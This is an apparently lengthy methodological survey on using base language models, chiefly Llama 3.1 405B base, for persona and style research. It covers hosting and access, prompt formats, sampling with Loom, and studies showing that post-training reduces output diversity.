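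OpenRouter's page for the model, *Meta: Llama 3.1 405B (base)*, dates from August 2, 2024. The page at one time listed a price of $4 per million tokens for both prompt and output, and OpenRouter has also listed the model at $2. Both listings gave a context window of 32,768 tokens, a quarter of what the model supports.

Few people were paying to use the model. In one daily snapshot, OpenRouter recorded 829 output tokens and 10 prompt tokens, worth about a third of a cent at $4 per million. That count excludes Hyperbolic's direct customers, but a company that dedicates two server nodes to one model needs far more revenue than this, so it is not surprising that the service ended.

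Hyperbolic's *Inference overview* states that base completion models from its previous service are no longer available, and requests to the old address return an error. As of October 2026, Hyperbolic sells eleven models, including Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, all through a chat interface.

The remaining listings are not much help. OpenRouter still lists the base model, now with a context window of 131,072 tokens, but shows no price or host. ModelsLab, a reseller, offers the model at $4 per million tokens (*Meta: Llama 3.1 405B (Base)*, 2026), but advertises it with system prompts, function calling and multi-turn chat, none of which suits a base model. This may just be text that the company puts on every page, or the service may wrap each prompt in a chat format, which would ruin most base-model experiments. A researcher could check by sending half a sentence from a novel and seeing whether the model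 finishes it. Without such a check, researchers have no host of the 405B base that they can count on in late 2026.

Hosts are also withdrawing the instruct version. AWS's *Llama 3.1 405B Instruct* gives July 7, 2026 as the date Amazon's cloud stopped serving it. Databricks, which sells data and AI services to companies, had already ended fine-tuning of the 405B on January 30, 2025, according to its *Generative AI models maintenance policy*. It stopped selling the 405B by the token on February 15, 2026, according to Microsoft's version of the same policy.

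### What one study costs

Suppose a researcher has 1,000 prompts of 1,000 tokens each and wants eight continuations of 500 tokens for every prompt. If each continuation needs its own request, the host processes

- 8,000 × 1,000 = 8 million prompt tokens, and
- 8,000 × 500 = 4 million output tokens.

At OpenRouter's old price of $4 per million, those 12 million tokens would have cost $48, or $24 at the lower price. A host that returns eight continuations from one request and charges for the prompt only once would have billed 5 million tokens, or $20 at the higher price. Putting 30,000 tokens of example text in front of every prompt would have raised the study's cost from $48 to $1,008.

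The computing time to run the model on rented hardware need not cost much more. If a GPU rents for $3 an hour and two nodes together generate 1,000 tokens a second across many simultaneous requests, the 4 million output tokens take about 67 minutes and cost $54. Copying the 810 GB of weights onto the machines at 1 GB per second adds about a quarter of an hour. Real prices and speeds vary a lot, and the first attempt rarely works, so a few hundred dollars is a safer budget.

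Getting 16 GPUs to work together is a bigger obstacle. With the hosted service, a linguist or psychologist could run the whole study with a short script. Now they need an engineer or have to use a smaller model.

Waiting for Meta's approval can also delay research. Users must request access before downloading the weights from Hugging Face, where some have posted about pending requests, a rejection, and a refusal in Canada.

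### Text, probabilities and internals

Hosts usually offer only the lowest level of model access. In *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (2023), Bucknall and Trager reviewed the kinds of access used in published safety research and interviewed AI researchers about what they needed. For persona research, their detailed scheme reduces to three levels.

The lowest level of access is text sampling, where the researcher sends a prompt and gets a continuation. That is enough to count how often the model writes a hostile narrator, or to compare its style with a human author's. Bucknall and Trager found that it was also enough for many model evaluations at the time.

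With token probabilities, a researcher can measure rare outputs directly. If a base model finishes an AI character's sentence with "paperclips" once in 10,000 tries, a researcher would have to sample about 10,000 continuations to see it once, but could get the word's probability with a single request. Probabilities also allow a test that *Getting Started with Base Models* recommends, which is to check how much probability a supposed base model assigns to assistant-style answers in a question-and-answer conversation. But many services return probabilities only for the few most likely tokens, which leaves out rare words.

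The highest level of access covers activations and fine-tuning. Researchers need to read activations to find out whether the model represents a character internally, and to change them to test whether that representation affects the text. Fine-tuning lets them see which persona results from training the base model on new data. Bucknall and Trager treat inspecting, modifying and fine-tuning as separate categories, but researchers normally need the weights for all three.

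Saving the model's activations takes a lot of storage. According to *Parallelization Strategies for Dense LLM Deployment* (2026), the 405B has 126 layers, with 16,384 numbers in each layer's main output. At two bytes per number, these outputs take up about 4.1 MB per token. For the 4 million output tokens in the study above, saving every layer would take 16.5 TB, while saving one layer would take 131 GB. Researchers therefore have to choose their layers in advance or compute what they need as the model runs.

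The National Deep Inference Fabric, an American academic project, runs large open models and lets researchers read and change their activations remotely. This would suit the 405B well, but it is unconfirmed whether the project serves the 405B base in late 2026, so researchers should ask before designing an experiment around it.

The researchers Bucknall and Trager interviewed had dropped some projects because they couldn't get access to suitable models, and they often couldn't explain a result because they knew too little about how a model was made. Bucknall and Trager recommended that companies offer research interfaces with token probabilities, fine-tuning, more information about training data, stable model versions and access to families of related models. The downloadable Llama 3.1 models do well on almost all of these except training data, but the hosted 405B base offered much less.

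### Studies that sampled the 405B base

People often recommend the 405B base, but it appears in little published research. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) is the only study that clearly sampled it, though others may exist. Milička, Marklová and Cvrček, the three Prague linguists who wrote it, suspected that post-training narrows a model's range of styles.

The researchers split English texts from many genres in two, gave each model the first 500 words, and compared its continuation with the real second part. They ran both the base and instruct versions of the 405B at 16-bit precision. The base models needed no instructions. The instruct models tended to treat the passage as a problem to solve, for example by summarizing or rating it, so the researchers also instructed them to continue in the same style for at least five thousand words.

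To compare styles, Milička and colleagues used a method from the linguist Douglas Biber, which counts 67 features of grammar and vocabulary and combines them into six dimensions. One runs from chatty, involved language to dense information, and another measures how much a text resembles a story. For each dimension d, they took the average difference between the human and the model text and divided it by a standard error, SE, from the differences between the two halves of the human texts:

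b_d = average(human − model) / SE_d

A model's overall score is the length of the vector of these six values, √(b₁² + … + b₆²), so a lower score means a more human-like style.

Llama 3.1 405B base came closest to human style in English of all the models and settings tested, including GPT-4.5 and several versions of Claude and Gemini. Its average shift in style was comparable to the difference between the two halves of a human text. In one sample from a memoir about hope, it kept the author's plain, hesitant voice, while GPT-4.5 used many adjectives and invented a sick husband called Derek. The instruct version of the 405B also did well on many texts but failed completely on others, where its output clustered at an extreme of dense, informational prose.

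This is good evidence that the 405B base can pick up a voice from 500 words and keep it, but weaker evidence about what post-training did, because the instruct model also got an instruction that the base model did not. The score also averages differences that can be positive or negative, so a model that makes half the texts too chatty and the other half too formal could get a nearly perfect score. Milička and colleagues partly address this by also plotting the individual texts. They found no continuation that copied an original, but the model may have seen some of the texts in pretraining, which could help it imitate them without copying.

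Neither the base nor the instruct version of Llama produced usable text in Czech, and base models in general tended to repeat fragments or switch to English. A researcher who wants to simulate people from different countries in their own languages can't assume that the 405B's performance in English carries over.

Milička and colleagues also tested davinci-002, OpenAI's old public base model, which they say learned from text uncontaminated by other language models. It did especially well on the dimension that measures how much a text depends on a shared situation, where most models failed. They couldn't rule out that Llama had been trained on other models' output. The 405B still scored better than davinci-002 overall, so any contamination evidently didn't stop it from imitating human style, at least on these measures.

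Other studies in this area used smaller base models or larger instruct models:

- *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) compares the base and instruct versions of Llama 3.1 8B, run locally with 4-bit weights.
- *Spotting Out-of-Character Behavior* (2025), on how well models stay in character, uses the base versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. Its instruct models go up to 70B.
- *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (2025) simulates survey respondents with Llama 3.1 at 8B, 70B and 405B, all of them instruct models on a hosted service.

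Hosting explains part of this pattern. *Spotting Out-of-Character Behavior* used Llama and Mistral instruct models through a hosting company, but ran the base models with vLLM, a program for serving models on one's own or rented GPUs. Doing this is easy for a model with 8 billion parameters but takes substantial work for one with 405 billion.

Small models are also cheap enough to run many times, but not all researchers do this. *The Last Fingerprint* reports that the 8B base used four em dashes in 8,186 words and the instruct model none in 9,241. If both models used em dashes at the same rate, all four would still appear in the base model's text about one time in twenty. The difference in markdown, the symbols that chatbots use for headings and bullet points, is larger, with 28 features against 5. *The Last Fingerprint* attributes such patterns to training data full of markdown, but Meta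 removed markdown markers from its web text because they made its models worse. If the explanation is right for Llama, the markdown in its training data must have come from another source, perhaps code repositories.

### When a host drops the model

When OpenAI withdrew code-davinci-002, nobody outside the company could run it again. Hyperbolic's withdrawal is less serious, since anyone with Meta's permission and enough GPUs can still load the same 405B weights. But the original results also depended on the host's precision, software and default sampling settings, which can change without notice. OpenRouter adds another source of variation, since it routes requests among providers and falls back on others to keep a model available. If several providers host the model, half of a study's samples could come from a 16-bit copy and half from an 8-bit one.

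The replacements that companies suggest don't solve the problem for researchers. Databricks recommended Llama 3.1 70B, which has about a sixth of the parameters, to customers who fine-tuned the 405B. It recommended OpenAI's GPT OSS 120B, an instruct model, to those who paid for the 405B's output by the token. Either may suit a business, but using one in a study of how a large base model writes characters would change the subject of the study.

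A paper that uses a hosted base model should record the exact checkpoint, the precision, the sampling settings and the dates of the requests, and include the raw continuations. Milička and colleagues put their generated texts online, so other linguists can redo the analysis or apply a different one even if they can't query the model. Without access to the model, though, they can't try a new prompt, which is usually the first thing a skeptic wants to do.

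Even people who run the weights themselves should record which version of the accompanying files they used. A Hugging Face contributor has proposed changing a setting in the 405B base's files that controls whether the software cleans up spaces around punctuation when it converts tokens to text. The change wouldn't affect the model's probabilities, but it could affect the results of a study of punctuation.

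## How researchers get a persona out of a base model

A researcher can tell an instruct model to speak as a retired customs officer, usually in the system prompt, a block of text at the start of the input that post-training teaches the model to obey. A base model has had little or no such training, so it may well respond to a role-play instruction by writing another one, just as it continues one quiz question with the next.

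To get a persona from a base model, a researcher has to write the start of a document that the persona's words or actions would naturally continue. In the notation used earlier, the prompt has to make p(a | context) high for the intended character *a*. Researchers commonly use four formats.

### Four formats

The simplest way is to give the model a transcript in the play-script style described earlier that breaks off right after the persona's name and a colon. The model writes the answer and then keeps going, because most transcripts continue. The researcher therefore sets a stop string, usually the other speaker's label, and the program ends the generation when that text appears. A prompt that ends with a space after the colon can lead to worse text, because most tokenizers treat the space before a word as part of that word, which makes the trailing space an unusual sequence of tokens.

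A prefill gives the model the first few words of the persona's own text. Lu and colleagues wanted to know what character a base model writes when nothing in the prompt says who is speaking. They used prefills such as "My job is to" and "I would describe myself as," and sampled 400 completions of up to 512 tokens for each prefill in each experimental setting. Almost anything can follow such an opening, so they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 summarize each completion in a few words, then sort the completions into eight to ten broad categories. When a speaker listed many traits, the researchers counted only the first three.

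Even a bare opening like "My job is to" makes some personas more likely than others. People who write those words are usually explaining their work to someone, so the model should produce consultants more often, and hermits less often, than it would after "Last night I dreamed."

A third format describes the persona in the third person. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, needed base models to show traits, such as evil and sycophancy, that earlier researchers had drawn from instruct models with system prompts. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro to turn each system prompt into a description of a man named Alex, and each question into a situation. A user's question about what to do with a neighbor's lost wallet became "If Alex found his neighbor's lost wallet with a lot of cash inside," and the base model finished the sentence. For the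 evil trait, one description says that Alex aims to make others suffer, and the opposite description says that he has a strong ethical compass.

In the last format, the researcher writes a prompt containing several short texts by the persona and leaves room for one more. The model can infer from these examples how the persona writes, even if the prompt never describes the persona.

For the evil trait, Moskvoretskii and colleagues compared the description with two other formats on OLMo-3 7B: sample dialogues followed by a new dialogue that broke off before Alex's turn, and sample stories followed by a new situation. A judge model checked whether the continuations made sense and showed the intended character. With the description, 72% of the generated pairs passed, compared with 28% with the stories and 14% with the dialogues.

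By these figures, the description is the best choice for anyone who needs a lot of usable text, but it's also the most leading of the three. It states what Alex is like, so the model only has to stay consistent with it. A high pass rate therefore shows that the model can follow a character sketch, but it's weak evidence of how often the model would write an evil character unprompted. The dialogues were also short everyday conversations, which gave Alex little opportunity to be evil.

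### One question in four formats

Suppose the persona is Ruth, a retired customs officer who trusts nobody, and the question is what she would do if she found her neighbor's wallet with a lot of cash inside.

| Format | What the model receives | What the text implies |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | A heading for a radio interview with Ruth, a retired customs officer who trusts nobody. The interviewer asks about the wallet, and the text ends after Ruth's name and a colon. | Someone wrote down a conversation, and Ruth knows that people are listening. |
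| Prefill | "I spent thirty years in customs and I trust nobody. Yesterday I found my neighbor's wallet, full of cash, so I" | Ruth is writing about something that happened, and thought it worth telling. |
| Third-person description | "Ruth is a retired customs officer who trusts nobody. If Ruth found her neighbor's wallet, full of cash, she" | A narrator knows Ruth well and describes her accurately. |
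| Examples in context | Three questions on other subjects, each with a short, suspicious answer by Ruth, then the question about the wallet and an empty space. | One person answered all the questions, and the next answer will resemble the others in length and tone. |

The four prompts pose nominally the same question but produce different kinds of answers. The transcript shows what Ruth says in public, the prefill shows what she did, and the description gives a narrator's opinion of what she would do. Even a stable persona can therefore give different answers. Ruth might promise on the radio to return the wallet at once, but say in her own account that she counted the money first in case the neighbor accused her of taking some.

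The examples need the most care. If one of the three sample answers is about money or lost property, the researcher has more or less supplied the answer. The examples also set things the researcher may not have meant to set, such as the length of the answer. After three one-sentence answers, the model will probably write one sentence about the wallet.

A researcher who compares two models should therefore use the same format for both. A claim about how a model portrays a character is more convincing if it holds in several formats. Some researchers write a whole life story for the persona, mostly to simulate survey respondents.

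### URIAL: an assistant from three examples

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, used examples to make base models act as assistants without changing their weights. Their method, URIAL, puts the same 1,011-token prompt in front of every request. The prompt begins with a description of a helpful, polite and honest assistant, taken from the system prompt of Llama 2's chat model. It then gives three questions with answers, about renewable energy, how a detective can get a confession without violating the suspect's rights, and how to torture a friend who stole some money.

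Lin and colleagues wrote the answers in ChatGPT's style. Each opens by engaging with the question, gives a numbered list where appropriate, and ends with a short summary. The reply about the friend comforts the user, explains what is wrong with the idea, and suggests better ones.

They then tested several models on 1,000 requests, with OpenAI's models rating the replies from 1 to 5 for qualities such as helpfulness, clarity and safety. The average scores for Llama 2 7B were:

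- 2.90 for the base model with a bare question template
- 3.18 for the base model with plain examples
- 4.33 for the base model with URIAL
- 4.47 for the chat model that Meta made from it

URIAL scored 4.63 with the base version of Mistral 7B, while Mistral's own instruct model scored 4.44. With a different set of three examples, URIAL scored 4.64, so the exact choice of questions doesn't seem to matter much.

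The gap between 3.18 and 4.33 is the most interesting result for persona research. Both prompts show the model that an answer follows a question, but only URIAL shows it how the assistant talks. But URIAL also adds a description of the assistant, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the style of the examples. The judges were also OpenAI models, which may be biased toward lists and summaries in the style of ChatGPT.

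URIAL shows that a base model can play an assistant that the researchers have described in detail. It can't show what assistant the model would write without that description, which is what the prior P(h) in the persona selection account concerns. A prompt for studying that prior should include as little about the assistant as possible.

Lin and colleagues also took replies from chat models and checked how highly the base model ranked each token. The base version of Llama 2 7B ranked the chat model's token first 77.7% of the time, and in its top three 92.2% of the time. The models differed mostly on words such as "However," "Thank" and "Remember," and early in the reply. They conclude that post-training mainly teaches a style, and that the base model already had most of the knowledge. They note that the opening "Thank you for asking! The" is enough to make the base model answer fluently.

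This is good evidence that prefills work, but weaker evidence that the two models are nearly the same. At each point the base model had read everything the chat model had written so far, so it was in effect continuing an ever longer prefill by the Assistant. On its own, it might have chosen a different word early on and produced a very different reply. The words that Lin and colleagues classify as stylistic are also a large part of what persona researchers want to measure.

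URIAL also seems to weaken as a conversation goes on. Lin and colleagues say that it can handle several turns if the researcher adds the earlier ones to the prompt, and give a case study. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (2024) tested this more systematically on base models from Llama 2 7B to GPT-4 base. Their second-turn scores were significantly worse than those of instruct models. The suggested reason is that URIAL's examples contain only single exchanges, so nothing in the prompt shows the model what a follow-up looks like.

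### Sampling and choosing with Loom

Researchers usually generate several continuations of a prompt. *Getting Started with Base Models* prints a sample request for this, with a limit of 150 tokens and a temperature of 0.7. Temperature, T, divides the token scores z in the earlier formula for the odds between two tokens:

pᵢ / pⱼ = exp((zᵢ − zⱼ) / T)

Sampling at a temperature of 0.7 turns a tenfold difference in probability between two tokens into a 27-fold one, which tends to make the prose cleaner and the characters more ordinary. At a temperature of 1, the samples follow the model's own probabilities, so this is the right setting for estimating how common a persona is. Lin and colleagues always took the most likely token, which gives one reply per prompt and doesn't show the range of possible replies. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* found that the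 quality of Mistral 7B's answers depended on these settings, with or without URIAL.

Loom, a tool associated with Janus, generates several continuations of an opening the user writes and stores them as branches of a tree. The user picks one for the model to continue and can return to an earlier branch at any time. *Researchers and writers can apply for proxy access* recommends Loom to newcomers, along with Loomsidian, a version that runs inside the note-taking program Obsidian.

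People who spend a lot of time with base models often work this way, and it's a good way to find out what a model can do. But the person choosing shapes the result, and may be responsible for most of the final text's character even if the model wrote every word. If a hostile narrator turns up in 10% of continuations, at least one will appear among eight branches 57% of the time, and a user who finds him interesting will pick him. The effect builds up with repeated choices. Someone who picks one of eight branches five times in a row has selected one of 8⁵ = 32,768 possible paths.

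A researcher can answer part of this objection by publishing the whole tree, since Loom also stores the rejected continuations. Readers can then see that the hostile narrator appeared in one branch of eight. The other part of the objection concerns scoring, because the researcher's hopes and expectations can influence their judgment of which branches are hostile. It's better to shuffle all the branches and give them to a scorer who doesn't know which ones the researcher chose or which model wrote them.

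The deeper branches in Loom aren't a fair sample of what follows the original prompt, because they all continue text that the user picked. Only the first set of branches is a fair sample, unless a program chooses the path at random. So it makes sense to explore with Loom first, then settle on one prompt and draw a few hundred independent continuations from it. The researcher should also report the prompts that didn't work, since picking the best of twenty prompts is also a form of selection.

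### How continuations go wrong

According to Lin and colleagues, base models given a plain question tend to repeat it, invent more questions, add background, or answer it unhelpfully. These are all reasonable ways to continue a document, and they cause trouble mainly when software treats the whole output as the persona's answer.

In a transcript, the most common problem is that the model also writes the other speakers' turns. If Ruth's answer ends after two sentences and the interviewer then speaks for a paragraph, a program that scores the whole text will mostly score the interviewer's words. Using "Interviewer" as a stop string prevents this unless the model changes the label to "Host." Stopping at a line break catches more cases but also cuts off any answer after its first paragraph.

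The text can also turn into another kind of document. An interview may end and be followed by a reader's comment, an advertisement or the next article on the page. Generating shorter continuations helps, and so does a prompt that makes clear how long the document is, such as a numbered list of ten questions.

Over a long text, the model can drift away from the persona, because its own output also serves as evidence about who is writing. Suppose Ruth's description makes a suspicious narrator 20 times as likely as an ordinary one, and each bland sentence is twice as likely to come from the ordinary one. After five bland sentences, the odds are 32 to 20 against the suspicious narrator, and the sixth sentence will probably be bland too. A researcher can repeat the description later in the text, or start again from the original prompt before the persona is lost.

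It isn't clear how quickly this happens. *Spotting Out-of-Character Behavior* found only weak correlations (−0.31 to −0.12) between the number of sentences in a text and how consistent its persona was. But the tasks asked for 300 words at most, and nine of the twelve models were instruct models.

### When a behavior doesn't appear

If a base model never writes the behavior that a researcher is looking for, either the model lacks it or the prompt made it improbable. The chance of seeing a behavior depends on what kind of document, *d*, the model turns the prompt into:

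p(behavior | prompt) = Σ_d p(d | prompt) · p(behavior | prompt, d)

Suppose Ruth, a customs officer, keeps the cash in 40% of the continuations that become crime stories and in none of those that become newspaper profiles. If 5% of continuations become crime stories and the rest become profiles, she keeps the cash 2% of the time. A researcher who draws 50 samples then has a 36% chance of never seeing her keep it, and might conclude that the model can't write a dishonest customs officer. An opening that clearly belongs to a crime story would bring the rate close to 40%.

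A success is therefore more informative than a failure. One clear example of the behavior that wasn't copied from the prompt shows that the model can produce it. A failure shows only that the behavior is rare after that prompt, and with no examples in 50 samples, the true rate could still be about 6%.

To argue that a model lacks a behavior, a researcher should try several formats, add examples, and check whether the model gives the relevant words any appreciable probability. It also helps to run the same prompts on a larger model. If the larger model produces the behavior with most of them and the smaller one with none, the smaller model's low ability is a better explanation than the prompts.

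Prompts alone would evidently have led Moskvoretskii and colleagues to underestimate Apertus 8B's capacity for humor. Until late in its training, the model rarely produced usable humorous text from their descriptions. But they could still build a persona vector for humor from the usable continuations, and adding it to the model's activations had a larger effect on Apertus than on OLMo-3.

### A test of persona fidelity

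The same problem affects *Spotting Out-of-Character Behavior*, the most direct comparison of how well base and tuned models keep to a persona. It uses fifteen personas, one for each of the high, low and neutral levels of five personality traits. For extraversion, these are an extroverted person, an introverted person and someone who is neither. Each model answered interview questions, wrote an essay and wrote a Facebook post, 30 times per persona.

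Earlier tests usually gave a whole text one score, so a text that swung between shy and outgoing could pass as neutral. Here, GPT-4o scored every sentence from 1 to 5 on the trait in question, and the researchers dropped sentences that said nothing about it. They call this an atomic-level evaluation, and it gives three measures:

- Accuracy is the share of scored sentences that fall in the correct third of the scale.
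- Internal consistency is 1 − SD/2, where SD is the standard deviation of the sentence scores within one text.
- Retest consistency compares the spread of scores across repeated texts, and runs from −1 to 1.

| Model | Accuracy | Internal consistency | Retest consistency | Sentences that could be scored (interview, essay, post) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B base | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 61%, 50%, 55% |
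| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 95%, 68%, 81% |
| Mistral 7B base | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.67 | 58%, 51%, 55% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 93%, 89%, 88% |

The tuned models do better on every measure, and both base models' average accuracy is only about 8 points above what a model would get if it wrote the same way whatever its persona. Such a model's shares of high, neutral and low sentences would add up to 1, so its average accuracy over the three versions of a trait would be one third.

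However, the base models got the same kind of prompt as the instruct models: a system prompt such as "You are an introverted person", followed by the task as a second instruction. The published settings for the base models also include no stop strings. So the study tested them with the sort of prompt that suits them least. It shows that small base models are bad at following persona instructions, but it doesn't show how well they would portray an introvert if given a suitable opening to continue.

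The detailed scores suggest that the prompt mattered. In the interviews, where the questions are about personality, Llama's base model put the three extraversion personas in the right order, with average scores of 3.56 for the extravert, 2.90 for the neutral person and 2.40 for the introvert. In the Facebook posts the averages were 3.60, 2.61 and 3.10, so the introvert came across as more outgoing than the neutral person. The instruct model got the order right in both.

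In the posts, the base models played several neutral personas better than the tuned models did. For a person who is neither agreeable nor disagreeable, Mistral's base model had an accuracy of 0.68 and its instruct model 0.10, because the instruct model wrote very agreeable posts. This fits the researchers' suspicion that post-training pushes models toward socially desirable traits. But when Mistral's base model was told to play a disagreeable person, its posts had an average agreeableness of 3.39, close to the 3.24 for the neutral person. At least some of its success with the neutral persona probably came from writing middling posts whatever the instruction was.

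## What matched comparisons show about lost output diversity

Researchers use matched comparisons to find out how post-training affects the diversity of a model's outputs. They give a base model and one or more instruct models made from it the same task many times, then compare how widely each model's answers vary. The models have the same size, architecture and pretraining data, so none of these can explain a difference.

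For a prompt x, the base model has a distribution over answers, p₀(y | x), and post-training recipe k changes it to pₖ(y | x). If D measures diversity, the recipe's effect on diversity is D(pₖ) − D(p₀). Researchers estimate both terms from samples, so they need many answers to each prompt.

Comparing a base model with its post-trained version shows what one company's post-training did. When several post-training recipes have been applied to the same base model, researchers can also check whether the effect is specific to one recipe.

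### Random numbers

*Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) applied this design to Llama 3.1 at 8B and 70B. It compared each base model with Meta's instruct model and with three models from Tulu 3, a published post-training recipe. Tulu-SFT stops after supervised fine-tuning, Tulu-DPO adds direct preference optimization (DPO), and Tulu-Full then adds reinforcement learning.

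The simplest task was to produce a random integer from 0 to 10, with every number equally likely. West and Potts sampled each model until they had 1,500 usable answers. They measured the distance from a uniform distribution with Pearson's chi-square,

χ² = Σₖ (Oₖ − E)² / E

where Oₖ is how often the model gave the number k, and E is how often each number should appear. Take two invented models that each give 110 answers, so that E = 10:

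| Number | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 12 | 8 | 11 | 9 | 10 | 10 | 13 | 7 | 10 | 12 | 8 |
| Model B | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 60 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

For Model A, the squared differences add up to 36, so χ² = 3.6. For Model B, the number 7 contributes 50²/10 = 250 and the other ten numbers contribute 2.5 each, so χ² = 275. A fair random process would score about 10 on average, so Model A's unevenness is well within what chance would produce. χ² also grows with sample size. With 1,500 answers in the same proportions, Model B would score 3,750, so the scores are comparable only between samples of the same size.

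The real instruct models' answers scored roughly ten times as high for unevenness as their base models' answers, or more. Meta's instruct model was the most uneven of the four and answered 7 most of the time, while Tulu-SFT was the least uneven. The base models' most common answer was also 7, as it often is when people pick a number, so post-training seems to have strengthened an existing tendency.

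All the models, including the base models, were further from uniform at 70B than at 8B, so researchers can't assume that a larger base model will give more varied output.

West and Potts raised the temperature of the 8B instruct models, up to 3.0, until each model's next-token probabilities were at least as spread out as the base model's. The numbers the instruct models generated were still less uniform than the base model's, because much of the extra spread went to tokens that weren't valid answers.

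When the models wrote ten random numbers in one reply, the 8B base model's numbers were still the most uniform, with a χ² of 13.9 against 52.3 to 129.1 for the instruct models. At 70B, however, all three Tulu models (18.3 to 22.9) were more uniform than the base model (29.2), and only Meta's instruct model (43.6) was less uniform.

Tulu appears to do better here because the instruct models avoid repeats. Ten fair draws from eleven numbers contain no repeat only about once in 650 tries, and the most common result is three repeats. Three was also the most common number for both base models, but for every instruct model it was zero. A model that never repeats itself uses ten of the eleven numbers once each, which makes the totals nearly even. A chi-square test on those totals can't detect that the later numbers are partly predictable from the earlier ones.

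### Is it the prompt?

The instruct models in this study received their usual chat format, and the base models received plain text, sometimes with slightly different wording. So the prompts could account for part of the difference.

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, ran a test that rules this out for at least two model families. They took the difference between a base model's weights and those of its tuned version, and added a fraction α of it to the base model:

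θ(α) = θ_base + α(θ_tuned − θ_base)

Jang and colleagues kept the prompt the same throughout and had each model sample from stated distributions, such as a fair coin or a 70/30 choice. They measured the error as total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the actual and intended probabilities. A model that always answers "heads" for a fair coin has an error of 0.5. For Qwen2.5 7B, the average error rose from 0.198 with none of the update applied (α = 0) to 0.459 with the full update (α = 1), which gives the released model. The error reached 0.519 when the update was scaled up further (α = 1.25). OLMo-2 showed the same trend.

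More training alone doesn't have this effect. Qwen2.5-Coder, which was made by training the same base model on trillions more tokens of non-instruction data, had an error of 0.168, slightly better than the base model's 0.203.

Jang and colleagues also compared paired base and instruct models from three families at 7 to 8 billion parameters. The average error was 0.19 for Llama's base model and 0.34 for its instruct model, 0.20 and 0.45 for Mistral's, and 0.20 and 0.54 for Qwen's. The base models still weren't good samplers, since each failed both tasks with five unequal options. On the 70/30 choice, Llama's instruct model did better than its base model.

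### Games and poems

Generating random numbers is very different from simulating personas, and computers already have random number generators. West and Potts therefore also tested games in which a predictable player loses. In rock-paper-scissors, the opponent was a program that estimated the model's probability for each move and played the move that beat the most likely one. A model that plays rock half the time and the other moves a quarter each would lose 50% of rounds and win 25%, for a net score of −25. In hide-and-seek, the program searched the model's most likely hiding place. With seven places, a perfectly random player would score 71.4.

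| Model | Rock-paper-scissors, 8B | Rock-paper-scissors, 70B | Hide-and-seek, 8B | Hide-and-seek, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | −21.6 | −15.0 | 33.8 | 51.0 |
| Llama-Instruct | −36.9 | −50.1 | −13.0 | −38.0 |
| Tulu-SFT | −25.4 | −21.3 | −18.2 | 6.2 |
| Tulu-DPO | −34.9 | −34.0 | −50.0 | −30.2 |
| Tulu-Full | −40.1 | −33.6 | −55.2 | −33.6 |

The base model did best in every column. At 70B, the program found Llama-Instruct in 69% of hide-and-seek rounds and the base model in 24.5%. In rock-paper-scissors, the instruct models became more predictable after a win or a tie than after a loss, as people often do.

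The margins are less certain than the ranking. The program predicted moves from the model's next-token probabilities, while West and Potts took the actual move from the text the model wrote. If a base model more often begins with something other than a move, the program would predict its moves less well, and the base model would look like a better player than it is.

West and Potts asked the 70B models for four-line poems on everyday topics. Human raters compared the poems in pairs for originality, pleasantness or overall preference. Each contest included five poems each from the base model, Llama-Instruct and Tulu-Full. The base model wrote the most original poem on each of four topics, the most pleasant poem on none, and the preferred poem on one. Across the poems, preference correlated modestly with pleasantness (0.34) and almost not at all with originality (−0.08), which suggests why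 training on people's preferences might produce pleasant, predictable verse.

The study is small, with about eight comparisons per poem in each contest. Raters also judged originality against the other poems they saw, so a base model could score well with a style borrowed from its training data; the winning poem about sleep, for example, reads like Victorian verse.

The printed samples are still persuasive. Three of Llama-Instruct's five coffee poems open with "Rich aroma fills the air" and the other two with "Steaming cup, aromatic delight." All five of its poems about sleep begin with "Softly." The base model's coffee poems include one about adenosine receptors and one in which the drinker adds a drop of poison.

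### Stories and open-ended answers

Larger comparisons of longer texts show the same loss of diversity as the poems. *Mind the Gap* (Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues, 2025) compared base and instruct models from five families on 53 story ideas from Reddit, with 50 stories per idea. Each story began with the first 20 tokens of a different human story, which kept the base models from drifting into other kinds of text. The instruct models' stories were less varied on every measure. They were still less varied when the instruct models got the same plain-text prompt as the base models, and the chat format usually reduced variety further.

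Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed one base model, OLMo 3 7B, through twelve post-trained checkpoints on fifteen tasks. They drew 16 answers to each prompt and turned each into a vector representing its meaning. Their main diversity score is the average distance between pairs of vectors, where 0 means the answers have identical meanings. The score fell from 0.32 for the base model to 0.11 for the final instruct model and 0.12 for the final reasoning model. On story prompts it fell from 0.54 to about 0.20.

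On the same story prompts, the reasoning model's vocabulary became much more varied while its stories became more similar in meaning, a loss that is easy to miss if you look only at word choice. This is the worse combination for persona researchers, because many narrators may sound different and still tell the same story.

The training data seem to affect when the loss happens. The reasoning model's supervised fine-tuning used replies from only two other models and removed 62% of the base model's diversity. The instruct model's fine-tuning used a broader mix of sources and left diversity 38% below the base model's, but DPO then removed another 23%. Peeperkorn and colleagues had found that DPO reduced diversity more than any other stage in two earlier OLMo models. Checkpoints trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model kept 93% of its diversity on average.

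Some of the lost diversity comes from models making fewer errors. A model that gives 16 different wrong answers to a sum scores higher on diversity than one that has learned to get it right. Karouzos and colleagues therefore repeated the measurement on correct answers alone. On one coding test, less than 10% of the drop in diversity remained, so nearly all of it came from removing errors. On a test of following instructions, 83% remained. They also cite a 2025 study by Shypula and colleagues in which the high-quality outputs of preference-tuned models were more diverse than those of other models.

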